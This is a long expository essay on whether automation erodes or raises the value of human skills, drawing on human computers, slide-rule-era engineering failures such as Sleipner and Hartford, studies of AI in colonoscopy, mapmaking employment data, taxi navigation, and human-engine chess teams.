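On 27 August 1976, according to CERN, Klein found the 73rd root of a 500-digit number in two minutes and 43 seconds, which got him into the *Guinness Book of Records*. The feat is astonishing, but slightly easier than it sounds, because the 73rd root of any 500-digit number lies between about 6.85 million and 7.07 million. If the root is a whole number, its last digit matches that of the 500-digit number, and someone who knows logarithms by heart can narrow down the rest. No physicist needed the answer, but the record had value because a person had done it without a machine, which is also why people watch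 human chess players.

### Why the programmers did better than the prodigies

The human computers who became programmers already knew how to set out a problem, order the steps and notice when a result looked wrong. Electronic computers needed people to do all of this. Klein's gift was mainly for doing the calculation itself, which the machines took over.

But Klein did learn to program, so this can't be the whole explanation. He also had more competition. By 1964 more than 80 physicists and engineers at CERN were writing their own programs, and the laboratory taught FORTRAN in courses of about three weeks. These physicists knew what to calculate as well as how to program it, and Klein could offer them little beyond fast arithmetic, which they no longer needed. Sue Finley, a computer at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, learned FORTRAN in a week and went on to write software for space missions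 for decades. Programming was probably no harder for Klein to learn than for her, but her laboratory needed her as a programmer more than CERN needed him.

The prodigies and Prony's adders are good evidence for the first view, that a skill loses value once machines master it. They are weaker evidence for its claim about strategy, because arithmetic had never given them much power to lose.

Blanch, Vaughan and the ENIAC programmers fit the second view, since the skill of organising calculation became more valuable as the cost of calculation fell. The women at Langley show that people can sometimes move from the old job to the new one, if the old job already included part of the new one and their employer lets them. How often this happened is unknown, and Prony's adders and the *Almanac*'s home workers are reasons not to assume that it usually does.

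Even the third view has some support, because machines soon began to take over programming as well. In 1945 the ENIAC programmers had to set switches and plug in cables for each problem. By 1964 CERN's physicists could write something close to ordinary mathematics, and a program called a compiler translated it into instructions for the machine. Beck notes that people had once considered this method inferior because the translations were often inefficient. The compiler made programming easy enough for Finley to learn in a week and for physicists to do themselves, without a specialist.

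But the compiler did only the translation. People still had to decide what to calculate and how, and no compiler could learn to do that by itself. Vaughan worked with electronic computers until she retired, 13 years after her old unit closed. Finley, who began as a human computer in the late 1950s, was still a NASA engineer at 82.

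## Did engineers lose judgement with the slide rule?

Unlike human computers, engineers calculated as only one part of their job. When pocket calculators took over that part in the 1970s, engineers kept their profession and got their answers faster. But some argued that years of using a slide rule had taught them to notice when an answer was far too large or too small, and that people wouldn't learn this from using a calculator. If they were right, a machine can take over what looks like drudgery and leave people worse at the work that remains. That would count against the second view, according to which people become more valuable at that work.

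### Placing the decimal point

A slide rule multiplies by adding lengths. Its main scales run from 1 to 10, and each number's distance from the 1 is proportional to its logarithm. Adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product, so a user can lay one length after the other and read off the product.

To multiply 3.2 by 470 on a slide rule with scales 25 cm long, the user treats 470 as 4.7, because the scale has no 470. The mark for 3.2 is 12.6 cm from the start of the scale, and the mark for 4.7 is at 16.8 cm. These distances add up to 29.4 cm, which runs off the end, so the user lines up the other end of the slide instead. This subtracts 25 cm, and the answer appears at 4.4 cm, just past 1.50.

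The rule therefore shows the digits 1-5-0 but not whether the answer is 15, 1,500 or 150,000. The engineer has to round 3.2 to 3 and 470 to 500 to see that the answer must be near 1,500 (it is 1,504). Engineers who used slide rules made estimates like this all day.

Hewlett-Packard began selling the HP-35, the first pocket calculator with logarithms and trigonometric functions, in 1972. It cost $395, roughly $3,000 in today's money. Unlike a slide rule, it placed the decimal point for the user. Cheaper models soon followed, and by 1976 the leading American maker of slide rules, Keuffel & Esser, had stopped producing them. *The Slide Rule*, from the systems engineering society INCOSE, argues that engineers began to lose a working understanding of basic mathematics in 1972.

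The United States had more engineers at the end of the century than in 1972, and engineering still paid well. Drafters, who turned engineers' designs into finished drawings, fared worse because of computer-aided design, not calculators. Employment and pay don't show whether engineers' judgement declined, because structures collapse so rarely that employers could keep paying engineers well without noticing that mistakes had become more likely.

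### Petroski's argument

The best-known argument that judgement did decline is in *To Engineer Is Human* (1985), by the American civil engineer Henry Petroski. According to a 2006 profile in STRUCTURE magazine, a series of embarrassing failures in the late 1970s and early 1980s had made some laypeople wonder whether engineers had their technology fully under control. Petroski wrote the book to explain what engineering is.

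Petroski argued that slide-rule users needed a feel for magnitudes to get an answer, whereas people with a calculator or computer could get one without knowing roughly what to expect. A slide rule's three digits also reminded engineers that their answers were approximate, while ten digits on a screen can suggest a precision that the original measurements lacked.

He also thought that computers had changed the designs themselves. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) quotes his explanation that engineers who calculated by hand had no time to trim every part to the minimum, so they settled for structures that were heavier than necessary and probably safer. Computers make it practical to trim every part, which leaves little room for mistakes. This would be true even if engineers had lost no skill.

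The historian Eugene Ferguson similarly argued in Invention & Technology's *How Engineers Lose Touch* that good design still needs intuition gained from experience. One of his examples is the space shuttle Challenger, a strange choice because engineers had warned against that launch and managers overruled them.

### The Hartford roof

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut was a 91-by-110-metre lattice of steel bars. It collapsed under heavy snow early on 18 January 1978, when the building was empty. A few hours earlier, 5,000 people had watched a basketball game there.

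The engineers had chosen an unusual design to save money and relied on a computer analysis to show it was safe. Lev Zetlin Associates, the firm that investigated for the city, found that the computer model left out many of the lattice's smaller bars. The model also applied the roof's weight only where the main bars met, although some of that weight pressed on the middle of bars. The investigators concluded that a more complete model would have revealed the danger.

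The most serious mistake concerned bracing. A long, thin bar under compression tends to bow sideways, and a brace at its midpoint greatly increases its resistance to bowing. The load at which the bar buckles is proportional to 1/L², where L is the length between braces. According to Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse*, the designer and the software both used 4.57 metres for L. The actual length at the edges of the roof was 9.14 metres, which would have cut the bars' buckling load to about a quarter of what the design assumed. The investigators calculated that the load on the worst bars exceeded their capacity by 852%. The roof fell under 66 to 73 pounds per square foot, about half the 140 it should have been able to carry.

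(Other investigators disagreed about how the collapse began. One firm thought that the bars had twisted, and a consultant for the architect's insurers blamed a weld that connected the scoreboard to the roof.)

A hand calculation would not necessarily have helped, because an engineer who assumed a brace every 4.57 metres would have got the wrong answer with a slide rule too. Measurements gave a much better warning, showing that the frame, once in position, sagged twice as far as the computer analysis had predicted. The engineers replied that such differences between theory and practice were normal. An engineer doesn't need a trained feel for magnitudes to see that a factor of two is large, so their reply looks more like overconfidence than lost skill.

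The dates also make Hartford a poor example of what happens to engineers who never learned the slide rule. Design began around 1970 and the builders finished the roof in January 1973, so the designers had almost certainly trained on slide rules. Engineers of the slide-rule era had made comparable mistakes. The Quebec Bridge's engineers underestimated its weight and were slow to act on reports that parts under compression were bending. The bridge collapsed during construction in 1907, killing 75 workers.

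### The Sleipner platform

Sleipner A was a gas platform for the North Sea, designed to stand on a hollow concrete base 110 metres high. On 23 August 1991 its builder, Norwegian Contractors, was lowering the base into a fjord to prepare for fitting the deck when a wall cracked. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank within 18 minutes. The 22 people on board escaped, but the loss was about $700 million.

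The wall belonged to a tricell, one of the small triangular spaces between the base's round cells. Tricells were open at the top and filled with seawater, so their walls had to withstand the water's full pressure. The designers calculated the forces with the finite element method, in which a computer divides a structure into thousands of small blocks, works out the forces at certain points on each block and estimates the values in between. If the blocks are badly shaped or too few, the results can be wrong. Shear forces tend to make one part of a wall slide past the next. *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) reports that Statoil, the platform's owner, found the calculated shear forces were only 53% of their correct values where the wall failed.

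Shear is fairly easy to check by hand. Suppose a wall spans about four metres between its supports, with 65 metres of water on one side and air on the other. Water at that depth exerts a pressure of about 650 kilonewtons per square metre, so a strip of wall one metre high carries 2,600 kilonewtons. By symmetry, each end takes half, or 1,300 kilonewtons. A program that underestimated the shear by as much as the one used for Sleipner would give about 690, and an engineer who had done the sum would almost certainly notice the difference. NAFEMS (2016), an association for engineering simulation, recommends this kind of estimate for a similar wall, but notes that the bending forces depend on how flexible the parts are and have to be calculated by computer.

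But the hand calculation might not have saved the platform, because the designers had also overestimated the wall's strength. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) reports that the wall failed under about 65 metres of water. It had to withstand 70 metres, so with a safety factor of 1.5 it should have held until 105. The official concrete code predicted failure at 120 metres. If that prediction assumed the correct forces, an engineer could have calculated the shear correctly, checked it against the code and still approved the wall. Statoil's investigators also concluded that correct forces alone would not have led to a correct design, because the joint needed a separate analysis.

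Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, quotes a professor who said that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen that the results were wrong. Wackers replies that this was easy to see only after the accident. Outside reviewers had questioned the long, narrow blocks in the computer model, and the designers had asked two consultants to look into it. They kept the ones in the tricells, partly because an earlier platform's model had used similar shapes and the platform had been fine. Wackers goes too far in concluding that nobody made an error, and he relies partly on a report that the design team wrote to answer accusations against it. (Collins and Vecchio also had a client, the firm responsible for the structural engineering.)

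He is right that the engineers would have had to know where to look. They could still do the sums by hand, but they did them only in the places their software selected as critical. The software covered several thousand places on the structure under several hundred combinations of loads. Because the forces it used were too low and the strengths too high, it did not select the ends of the tricell walls.

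Experience might have led the engineers to check the tricell corners. The company already knew these were vulnerable, because they had cracked on one of its platforms in the 1970s. Somebody also proposed a minimum amount of steel at every level of the walls, whatever the computer results were, but the proposal failed because steel added cost and weight and everyone trusted the software. Collins and colleagues estimate that the wall could have held about 20 metres more water if the steel loops that stopped just below the crack had continued upwards. That would have raised its limit to 85 metres, which was still below standard, but the platform would probably have survived that day. This supports Petroski's argument about trimming better than his argument about lost skill.

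The engineers' response is also hard to reconcile with a general loss of skill. Finding the flaws in the software would have taken too long, since each day of lost gas production was worth perhaps $1 million. They designed a replacement by hand, using slide-rule-era methods from the first platforms of this type, 20 years earlier. They had finished the design, and the builders had completed most of the structure, before the new computer results arrived.

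### Calculators in schools

Teachers worried about a similar loss when calculators reached classrooms, and researchers could test for it by comparing pupils who used calculators with pupils who did not. Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, developed a way to combine such studies, and in 1986 he and Donald Dessart published a review of 79 of them. They found that using calculators alongside ordinary teaching improved the average pupil's pencil-and-paper skills in every grade except the fourth, where sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back.

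andygauge, in *The Calculator*, suggests that fourth-graders, who are about nine, are just then memorising arithmetic facts, so that a calculator spares them the effort that would fix the facts in memory. The explanation is plausible, but by the same reasoning calculators should have done at least as much harm to younger children, and the review did not find that. One odd result among a dozen or so grades could also be chance.

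*Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) combined 53 studies, and a version published in 2003 concluded that calculators had not hindered pupils' mathematical skills. These reviews are good evidence that people can use a machine without losing the skill if they also keep practising it, as chess players do when they train with engines. They are much weaker evidence about engineers who stop calculating by hand for 20 years. Most of the pupils were still learning arithmetic in the usual way, and a test of sums doesn't measure whether someone would doubt a wrong answer on a screen.

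### Doctors who used AI

The most widely discussed evidence of skill loss from AI concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors, with an average of 28 years' experience, at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and from then on they used it on some days and not on others.

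Before the AI system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Over the next three months, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648. This drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. With AI the figure was 25.3%, so the doctors did no better with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues point out that in a trial comparing only examinations done after the system arrived, AI would have appeared to raise the rate from 22.4% to 25.3%.

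There are good reasons for caution. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the busier doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that people with decades of experience can lose a skill in three months. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. In a later reply to critics, the researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating.

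A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm, so the Polish and Norwegian percentages are not directly comparable.

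| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after starting to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced Norwegian doctors were neither better nor worse after using AI than before. The result for experienced doctors is less reassuring than it looks, because the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

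The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors switched between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors had got into the habit of waiting for the computer's marks but had not lost the ability to find growths themselves. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors with AI may shift their attention to other parts of the examination, which need not be harmful. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off.

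### When a machine can also do the checking

Collins and colleagues concluded from Sleipner that engineers should always check a computer's results by hand. In 1991 a person was the obvious choice to do the checking. Even in 2001, Martin and Delatte saw no sign that programs would soon check their own work or foresee failures that the designer had missed. If AI can now do some of this, it may not matter much whether people still can.

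A good check must be independent of the original mistake. Suppose one design in 100 has a dangerous flaw. A checker who catches nine flaws in ten reduces that to one in 1,000. A second copy of the same program, using the same wrong assumption about bracing, catches none of the flaws that assumption causes.

The independent checker can also be software. After Sleipner sank, the Norwegian research institute SINTEF recalculated the forces with different software and got much higher values. A program from the University of Toronto predicted on its first run that the wall would fail under 62 metres of water, and the real figure was 65. Both groups already knew which wall to examine, which made their task far easier than the designers'. But software can examine thousands of walls, far more than an engineer with a slide rule could.

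Adding a person can make the result worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to the AI model GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. Suppose a machine is right in 92 cases out of 100 and a doctor overrules it in 20. If the doctor corrects five of its eight errors but replaces 15 correct answers with wrong ones, the score falls to 82. A human check is useful only if the person is right more often than the machine when they disagree. That was probably true of engineers checking finite element programs in 1991, at least for simple errors, but it may not stay true of people checking AI.

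People's judgement would still matter if the machine were unavailable, or if a supplier or a hostile state could cut off access to it. It would also matter where nobody can tell which of two machines is right until a structure fails or a strategy goes wrong. An organisation can keep the old skill as a backup, as some navigators do, but it has to pay people to practise something a machine normally does better.

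It also has to train new people. The doctors and engineers in these studies mostly had the skill before the machine arrived, so the studies can't show what happens to people who never learn it. The management researcher Matt Beane warns in *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, that AI makes senior engineers and programmers faster but can deprive younger ones of the chance to learn by working with them. In 1991 Norwegian engineers could return to hand methods that were only 20 years old, and some of the people who had used them were probably still working. A firm trying the same today would struggle to find anyone who had designed a platform without a computer.

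## Did cheaper maps raise demand for mapmakers and navigators?

Many map draftsmen did little except draw and letter by hand, whereas engineers calculated by hand as only one part of their job. Computers took over nearly all of the drawing and lettering between the 1970s and the 1990s, and most people now have a free map of the world on their phones. Mapmaking is therefore a good case for testing whether cheaper output creates enough new demand to keep experts valuable.

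### What mapmakers did by hand

A mapmaker first compiled the map, fitting surveys, aerial photographs and older maps together at one scale. The mapmaker then generalised it, deciding what to leave out and what to exaggerate. At a scale of one to a million, a road ten metres wide would be only a hundredth of a millimetre wide if drawn to scale. The mapmaker had to draw it much wider, then shift the railway beside it to keep the two from overlapping.

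Draftsmen turned the result into artwork for the printer. The Queensland Government's *Lettering and scribing* describes this work at its survey office. Before the Second World War, draftsmen lettered place names with crow quills, so evenly that users found it hard to believe the names were done by hand. After the war they ordered printed type on adhesive film and cut out each name with a scalpel, which took less skill. In the late 1970s and the 1980s they *scribed* lines, tracing a photographic image of each one with a sapphire tip that cut it into coated film.

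Each colour of ink needed its own printing plate. Lecture slides from UNBC (2025), a Canadian university, trace the layers in a *geographic information system* (GIS) back to these separate plates. A GIS is software that stores facts along with their locations, so that a planner can, for example, lay a map of flood zones over a map of houses. Programmers began developing such systems in the 1960s. According to Esri's *A New Academic Discipline Confronts Vast Technological Advancements*, machines first took over repetitive work such as engraving lines. (Esri sells GIS software.)

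Computers may have made drawing a map much faster, but the decisions can still take a long time. A geography professor told The Washington Times (2006) that a map that used to take days or months now took minutes. Trajectory Magazine's *Draftsmen and Road Scouts* describes Tom Harrison, who has made and sold maps on his own since the 1970s. He used to hike every trail in a park with a measuring wheel and now gets much of the data from park and forest agencies, but he still often works on a single map for years.

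The camera had already replaced one skilled trade in mapmaking. Before 1860, a craftsman copied the author's sketch onto copper, wood or stone and usually improved it. Photography let publishers print a pen drawing directly. Cook (2002), in *The Historical Role of Photomechanical Techniques in Map Production*, argues that map design became a separate activity in response to the amateurish maps and illegible lettering that followed. Henry Blackburn, who founded a professional illustration studio in 1874, later wrote that the illustrator was "taking the place, so to speak, of the wood engraver". Cook also finds that the cheaper methods helped the map trade grow during the twentieth century. In this case, cheaper maps created work for expert designers and draftsmen rather than for engravers.

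The draftsmen's new skills did not last as long as the engravers' had. Draftsmen normally drew in ink for the camera from about the 1880s until scribing came into general use in the 1960s, and electronic methods had almost entirely replaced both by the 1990s. Two intervals in one trade are hardly enough to show that each new skill lasts for less time than the one before, though a supporter of the third view might point to the drop from about 80 years to 30. People have now made maps with software for about as long as they scribed them.

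### Jobs and pay since 1999

American figures in roughly the present categories go back to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *1999 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* (2001), though those for surveying and mapping technicians start with the *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*. Cartographers and photogrammetrists (who take measurements from photographs) usually need a degree. The technicians, who collect and process the data, typically need only a high school diploma, according to the Bureau's *Surveying and Mapping Technicians*.

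| Occupation | Year | Jobs | Median annual pay | Approximate pay in 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartographers and photogrammetrists | 1999 | 6,150 | $39,950 | $77,000 |
| | 2005 | 11,260 | $48,250 | $80,000 |
| | 2021 | 12,610 | $68,900 | $82,000 |
| | 2025 | 14,260 | $81,390 | $81,000 |
| Surveying and mapping technicians | 2000 | 51,640 | $28,030 | $52,000 |
| | 2007 | 72,410 | $33,640 | $52,000 |
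| | 2025 | 58,010 | $54,240 | $54,000 |

The number of cartographers more than doubled, while their pay rose only slightly faster than prices. According to WageDex, which republishes the official figures, their median pay rose 24.3% between 2019 and 2025, almost exactly as much as pay in the typical occupation. This suggests that the supply of cartographers kept up with demand.

Suppose software cut the labour in each map to a quarter, as the machine did for each commission at the bridge firm in the first section. On the same assumptions, the 2.3-fold growth in cartographers' jobs since 1999 would imply an elasticity of demand of about 1.6. Starting from 2005 instead gives about 1.2. For technicians, the estimate is about 1.1 starting from 2000 and 0.8 starting from 2007, so whether demand appears elastic depends on the starting year.

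The fourfold saving is invented, and the other assumptions are doubtful too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* shows that most of the technicians worked for architectural and engineering firms. American house-building collapsed soon afterwards, so the fall in the technicians' numbers may have had more to do with construction than with maps.

A bigger problem is that the series starts in 1999, after software had already replaced most of the drafting, so it misses any draftsmen who lost their jobs in the 1970s and 1980s. Sampling error alone also means that the true number of cartographers in 1999 could have been anywhere from about 5,200 to 7,100. Even if it was 7,100, it rose by more than half by 2005, though some of that rise may come from employers reporting the same people under a different title.

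The categories also mix different kinds of work. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*, the 380 cartographers in the Fargo area earned an average of $13.23 an hour, compared with an average of $33.39 around Washington. The gap seems too large for the cost of living alone to explain. The technicians' category includes both people who make maps in an office and those who carry survey instruments across fields. The survey leaves out the self-employed, so it would miss an independent mapmaker like Harrison.

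Most importantly, the mapmaking figures leave out many people who work with geographic data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted people who wrote GIS software or designed GIS databases as software engineers or database administrators (*Earnings in geography jobs*, 2005). Cartographers earned a median of $46,080 in 2004, database administrators $60,650 and software engineers $74,980. If the GIS specialists earned about as much as others in those categories, the mapmaking figures left out much of the best-paid new work.

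GIS technicians don't have their own series either. Irvine Valley College lists them under "Computer Occupations, All Other", a category that had 435,370 jobs in May 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). If just 4% of those people worked on geographic data, they would outnumber all the cartographers. But the bureau mentions GIS technicians in its description of mapping technicians, so two people doing the same job could appear in different categories.

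The figures therefore can't show how many mapmaking jobs software created or destroyed in total. They rule out a simple collapse in demand for mapmakers, but they don't suggest that cheap maps made cartographers rich.

### Who gained from cheap maps

Much of the new demand for cartographers came from governments. Local governments employed 22% of cartographers in 2005 and 41% in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Cartographers and Photogrammetrists*. The Bureau expects government planning to create more jobs. A city that could once afford a new map only every few years can now map its water pipes, crime and traffic continually, and it needs somebody to decide what the maps should show.

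The economists Nagaraj and Stern treat a map as a combination of data and design, as the American Economic Association's *Navigating reality* (2020) explains. Collecting the data is expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing. Whoever controls the data can charge for it, keep it secret or give it away, and that choice could affect who gets the rest of the value.

States used to keep maps secret because a map could determine where a king sent his ships. Nagaraj and Stern's *The Economics of Maps* gives the example of the fifteenth-century Martellus map, which stretched Eurasia from 180 degrees of longitude to 240. That made Japan look much closer to Europe for anyone sailing west, as Columbus hoped to. Portugal and Spain kept official master charts of their discoveries, and in 1502 an Italian agent, Alberto Cantino, smuggled a copy of a Portuguese one to the Duke of Ferrara. The Soviet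 Union admitted in 1988 that it had falsified its public maps for decades.

Satellites have since made it very hard to hide a coastline, but a few governments control the satellites. The United States lets everyone use the Global Positioning System (GPS) for free. A supporter of older navigation methods told the Los Angeles Times (2015) that the country would probably have to shut GPS down in a national emergency, because enemies could use it. China, Russia and the European Union would still have satellite navigation, because they have built their own systems.

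Companies that own map platforms also gained, but it's hard to say how much, because Google gives its maps to the public for free and does not publish its profit from them. Much of the benefit probably went to users, including the many people who had seldom bought a map.

### Taxi drivers in Yokohama

Digital maps also changed the work of people who navigate for a living. Taxi drivers have to know how to reach a destination and where to find the next passenger. *AI, Skill, and Productivity* (Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2022) studies an AI system that helps with the second task. When a taxi is empty, the system predicts nearby demand and suggests the route most likely to lead to a passenger.

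The system's developer offered it free to about 500 drivers in Yokohama, Japan, for most of December 2019. The drivers could turn it on whenever they liked. The data cover 62,309 searches for passengers by 520 drivers.

Kanazawa and colleagues estimated that the system shortened drivers' searches for passengers by 5.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 9%. They compared each driver's searches with and without it, adjusting for the district and for the date and hour. Without these adjustments, searches averaged 15.6 minutes with the system on and 11.7 minutes with it off, but drivers tended to turn it on when passengers were scarce.

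The researchers ranked the drivers by how quickly they had found passengers in October and November. The system cut search times by 7.4% for the weakest third and 6.1% for the middle third, but by only 0.2% for the best third, which is indistinguishable from zero. The gap between the weakest and the best narrowed by 14%. Stronger and weaker drivers followed the advice about equally often, so the difference didn't arise simply because the best drivers ignored it.

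The remaining gap suggests that finding passengers takes more than predicting where they are. A good driver stops at the front of the queue at a red light, where people can see the taxi, and avoids driving behind another empty one.

Drivers spent about 58% of their working time searching for passengers, so cutting search time by 7% would let them carry about 4% more. That would raise their earnings, because they are paid a share of their fares. Yet 61% never turned the system on, and the rest used it for only a small share of their searches. A saving of about a minute per search may have been too small to notice.

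The study was not randomised, so the adjustments may have missed something. For example, a driver might turn the system on after noticing that a street was unusually quiet. Kanazawa and colleagues tried to account for this by using the fact that drivers were quicker to turn it on when passengers took them to unfamiliar districts. The estimate hardly changed, at 4.7%.

The study also can't show what would happen if every taxi in Yokohama had the system. A driver with a better forecast reaches passengers before other drivers do, so part of the 5% could come from that advantage and would disappear if everyone had the same advice. Drivers might then converge on the same street, and the average driver might gain little unless shorter waits persuaded more people to take taxis.

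### London's Knowledge

The evidence from London covers a whole city over a longer period. Black cab drivers there must pass an examination on the city's streets called the Knowledge. Other licensed drivers, including Uber's, can follow a map on a phone. They drive private hire vehicles, which passengers must book in advance.

Between 2013 and 2023, the number of black cabs fell from 22,200 to 15,100, while private hire vehicles rose from 49,900 to 89,600, according to the London Assembly's *The decline of London's iconic black cab* (2024). The combined number grew by about 45%, but a much smaller share of the vehicles had a driver who had memorised the streets. The decline has continued, and TaxiPoint's *Is There Light at the End of the Tunnel?* (2026) counted 15,938 licensed taxi drivers in May 2026, almost 9,000 fewer than ten years earlier.

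Satellite navigation alone can't explain why the Knowledge became less of an advantage for London's black-cab drivers. Drivers could buy it years before Uber arrived in London in 2012, yet the city still had more than 22,000 black cabs a year later. A driver who didn't know the city could follow directions but still needed a way to find passengers. The Knowledge lost most of its advantage only when ride-hailing apps let drivers find passengers on the same phone that gave them directions.

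Other causes contributed. The London Assembly's *TfL's taxi and private hire action plan* cites a report that lists both the cost of buying and running a taxi and the difficulty of the Knowledge as causes. A new driver can start earning on an app almost at once, or spend years studying and then buy an expensive cab. The licence figures also don't show how much the remaining black-cab drivers earn.

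Applications to take the Knowledge fell from 1,315 in 2015 to 444 in 2016 and 174 in 2021, according to Londonist's *More Taxi Drivers Are Taking The Knowledge Again*. (The article gives the first year as 2025, which must be a typo.) They have since partly recovered, reaching 742 by the end of November 2025, up 68.6%, according to Reeves (2025) in *Sadiq Khan urged to protect London's black cabs*. The average time to qualify had fallen from five and a quarter years in 2020 to three.

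Drivers who pass the examination may pick up people who hail a cab in the street. That right would be valuable even if every driver then followed a phone, so the recovery doesn't show that memorising streets is becoming more useful again. As with chess titles, a rule now protects much of the skill's value. But most passengers, unlike a chess audience, care mainly about reaching their destination, so they have less reason to support the rule if a phone navigates just as well.

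### Navigating by the stars

The US Naval Academy has a different reason for teaching celestial navigation, a skill that machines have surpassed. Before satellite navigation, a ship's officer could find the ship's position with a sextant, which measures a star's angle above the horizon. If a star is 60 degrees up, it is 30 degrees from directly overhead, so the ship is 30 degrees, or 1,800 nautical miles, from the point on Earth directly beneath the star. That places the ship somewhere on a circle around that point. A second star gives another circle, and the ship is at one of the two points where the circles cross. An error of a sixtieth of a degree in measuring the angle moves a circle by one nautical mile.

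The academy dropped this skill in stages. When it cut the course in the late 1990s, students still learned to use a sextant but entered the readings into a computer instead of doing the mathematics, according to TheBlaze's *There Was a Stir When the Naval Academy Stopped Teaching* (2015). Within years the academy had stopped teaching the subject altogether, and its 2010 curriculum manual didn't mention it.

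Teaching of celestial navigation resumed in the summer of 2015. ExecutiveGov quoted an officer at the academy as saying of computers, "The problem is there's no backup." An enemy can jam satellite signals. Students now also take two classes that cover the weaknesses of electronic navigation. But the U.S. Navy describes only three hours of instruction on the stars, with homework and tests. That is enough time to explain the principle, but surely not to make someone good at taking sightings from a moving deck.

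The Naval Academy also needed outside help to bring back celestial navigation. An instructor at the Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it, shared his materials, according to Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015). A foundation connected with the subject had disbanded in 2002 because, as one former navigator put it, the old celestial navigators had all died. If the Merchant Marine Academy had also stopped teaching the subject, officers would have had to relearn it mainly from books.

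A skill kept as insurance is worth having if the expected loss it prevents exceeds the cost of maintaining it. If training costs $1 million a year and the Navy expects to lose satellite navigation once every 50 years, the training must prevent at least $50 million of damage per outage to pay for itself. It could easily do that in a war, since one destroyer costs far more than $50 million.

The skill also has to help in the particular emergency a ship faces. Michigan Public (2016) mentions a Navy ship that ran aground partly because of problems with its electronic navigation system. A star sighting accurate to a mile or two is good enough for crossing an ocean but may not be precise enough to avoid a reef.

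The backup could also be a machine. A camera and a computer can measure the stars without a satellite signal, and other instruments can estimate a ship's position from its movements. These instruments would fail for different reasons from a GPS receiver, as a backup should, though many would still need electricity. The case for human navigators is strongest if a ship could lose all its electronics at once.

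A ship needs only a few people who can use a sextant as a backup. That need can justify paying for a small number of teachers and regular practice, but it doesn't bring back the jobs or the pay that the skill once supported.

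## How long did people add to the strength of chess engines?

A navigator with a sextant is useful mainly when the machines fail, but in other work people hope to improve what a machine does while it is running. Chess is the best place to test this hope because the same people have played with and without a chess engine (a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves), the rules never changed, and every game has a result. Players call a person and an engine on the same side a *centaur*.

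A machine can beat the best person before it is as good as the best team of person and machine. In between, people can still help a machine that would beat them. Amodei put this period at 15 to 20 years. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, quotes the writer Gwern, who lists subhuman, human and superhuman skill and adds a fourth category for cases like chess.

### Centaurs from 1998 to 2017

The first date is fairly clear. In February 1996 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue 4–2, and in May 1997 he lost the rematch 3½–2½. Six games are too few to prove that Deep Blue was better, but later engines left no doubt. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, gives the free engine Stockfish a rating of about 3,653, nearly 800 points above the highest that Magnus Carlsen has reached. A player 200 points ahead should score about 76%, and one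 800 points ahead about 99%. (People and engines earn their ratings in separate competitions, so the comparison is rough.)

After his defeat Kasparov proposed "advanced chess", in which both players consult an engine. He tried it against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998, and they tied 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Because the engines caught both players' tactical mistakes, Kasparov's better calculation gave him much less of an advantage.

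In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament was open to anyone, with any kind of help. Centaurs, or humans playing with engines, beat the strongest machines, and two American amateurs finished ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov said the amateurs were better at getting their computers to look deeply into a position (quoted in Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023, *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*). The same year Arno Nickel, a correspondence player who could use engines, won two games and drew one against Hydra, then the most powerful chess computer.

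By 2013 the advantage was harder to see. The economist Tyler Cowen, who had presented centaurs as a model for future work, acknowledged that engines had become so good that people added little. The idea remained popular elsewhere, and in 2016 the US deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, was promoting "centaur warfighting". In a freestyle tournament in spring 2017, an engine came first and the best centaur came third.

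### What people saw that engines missed

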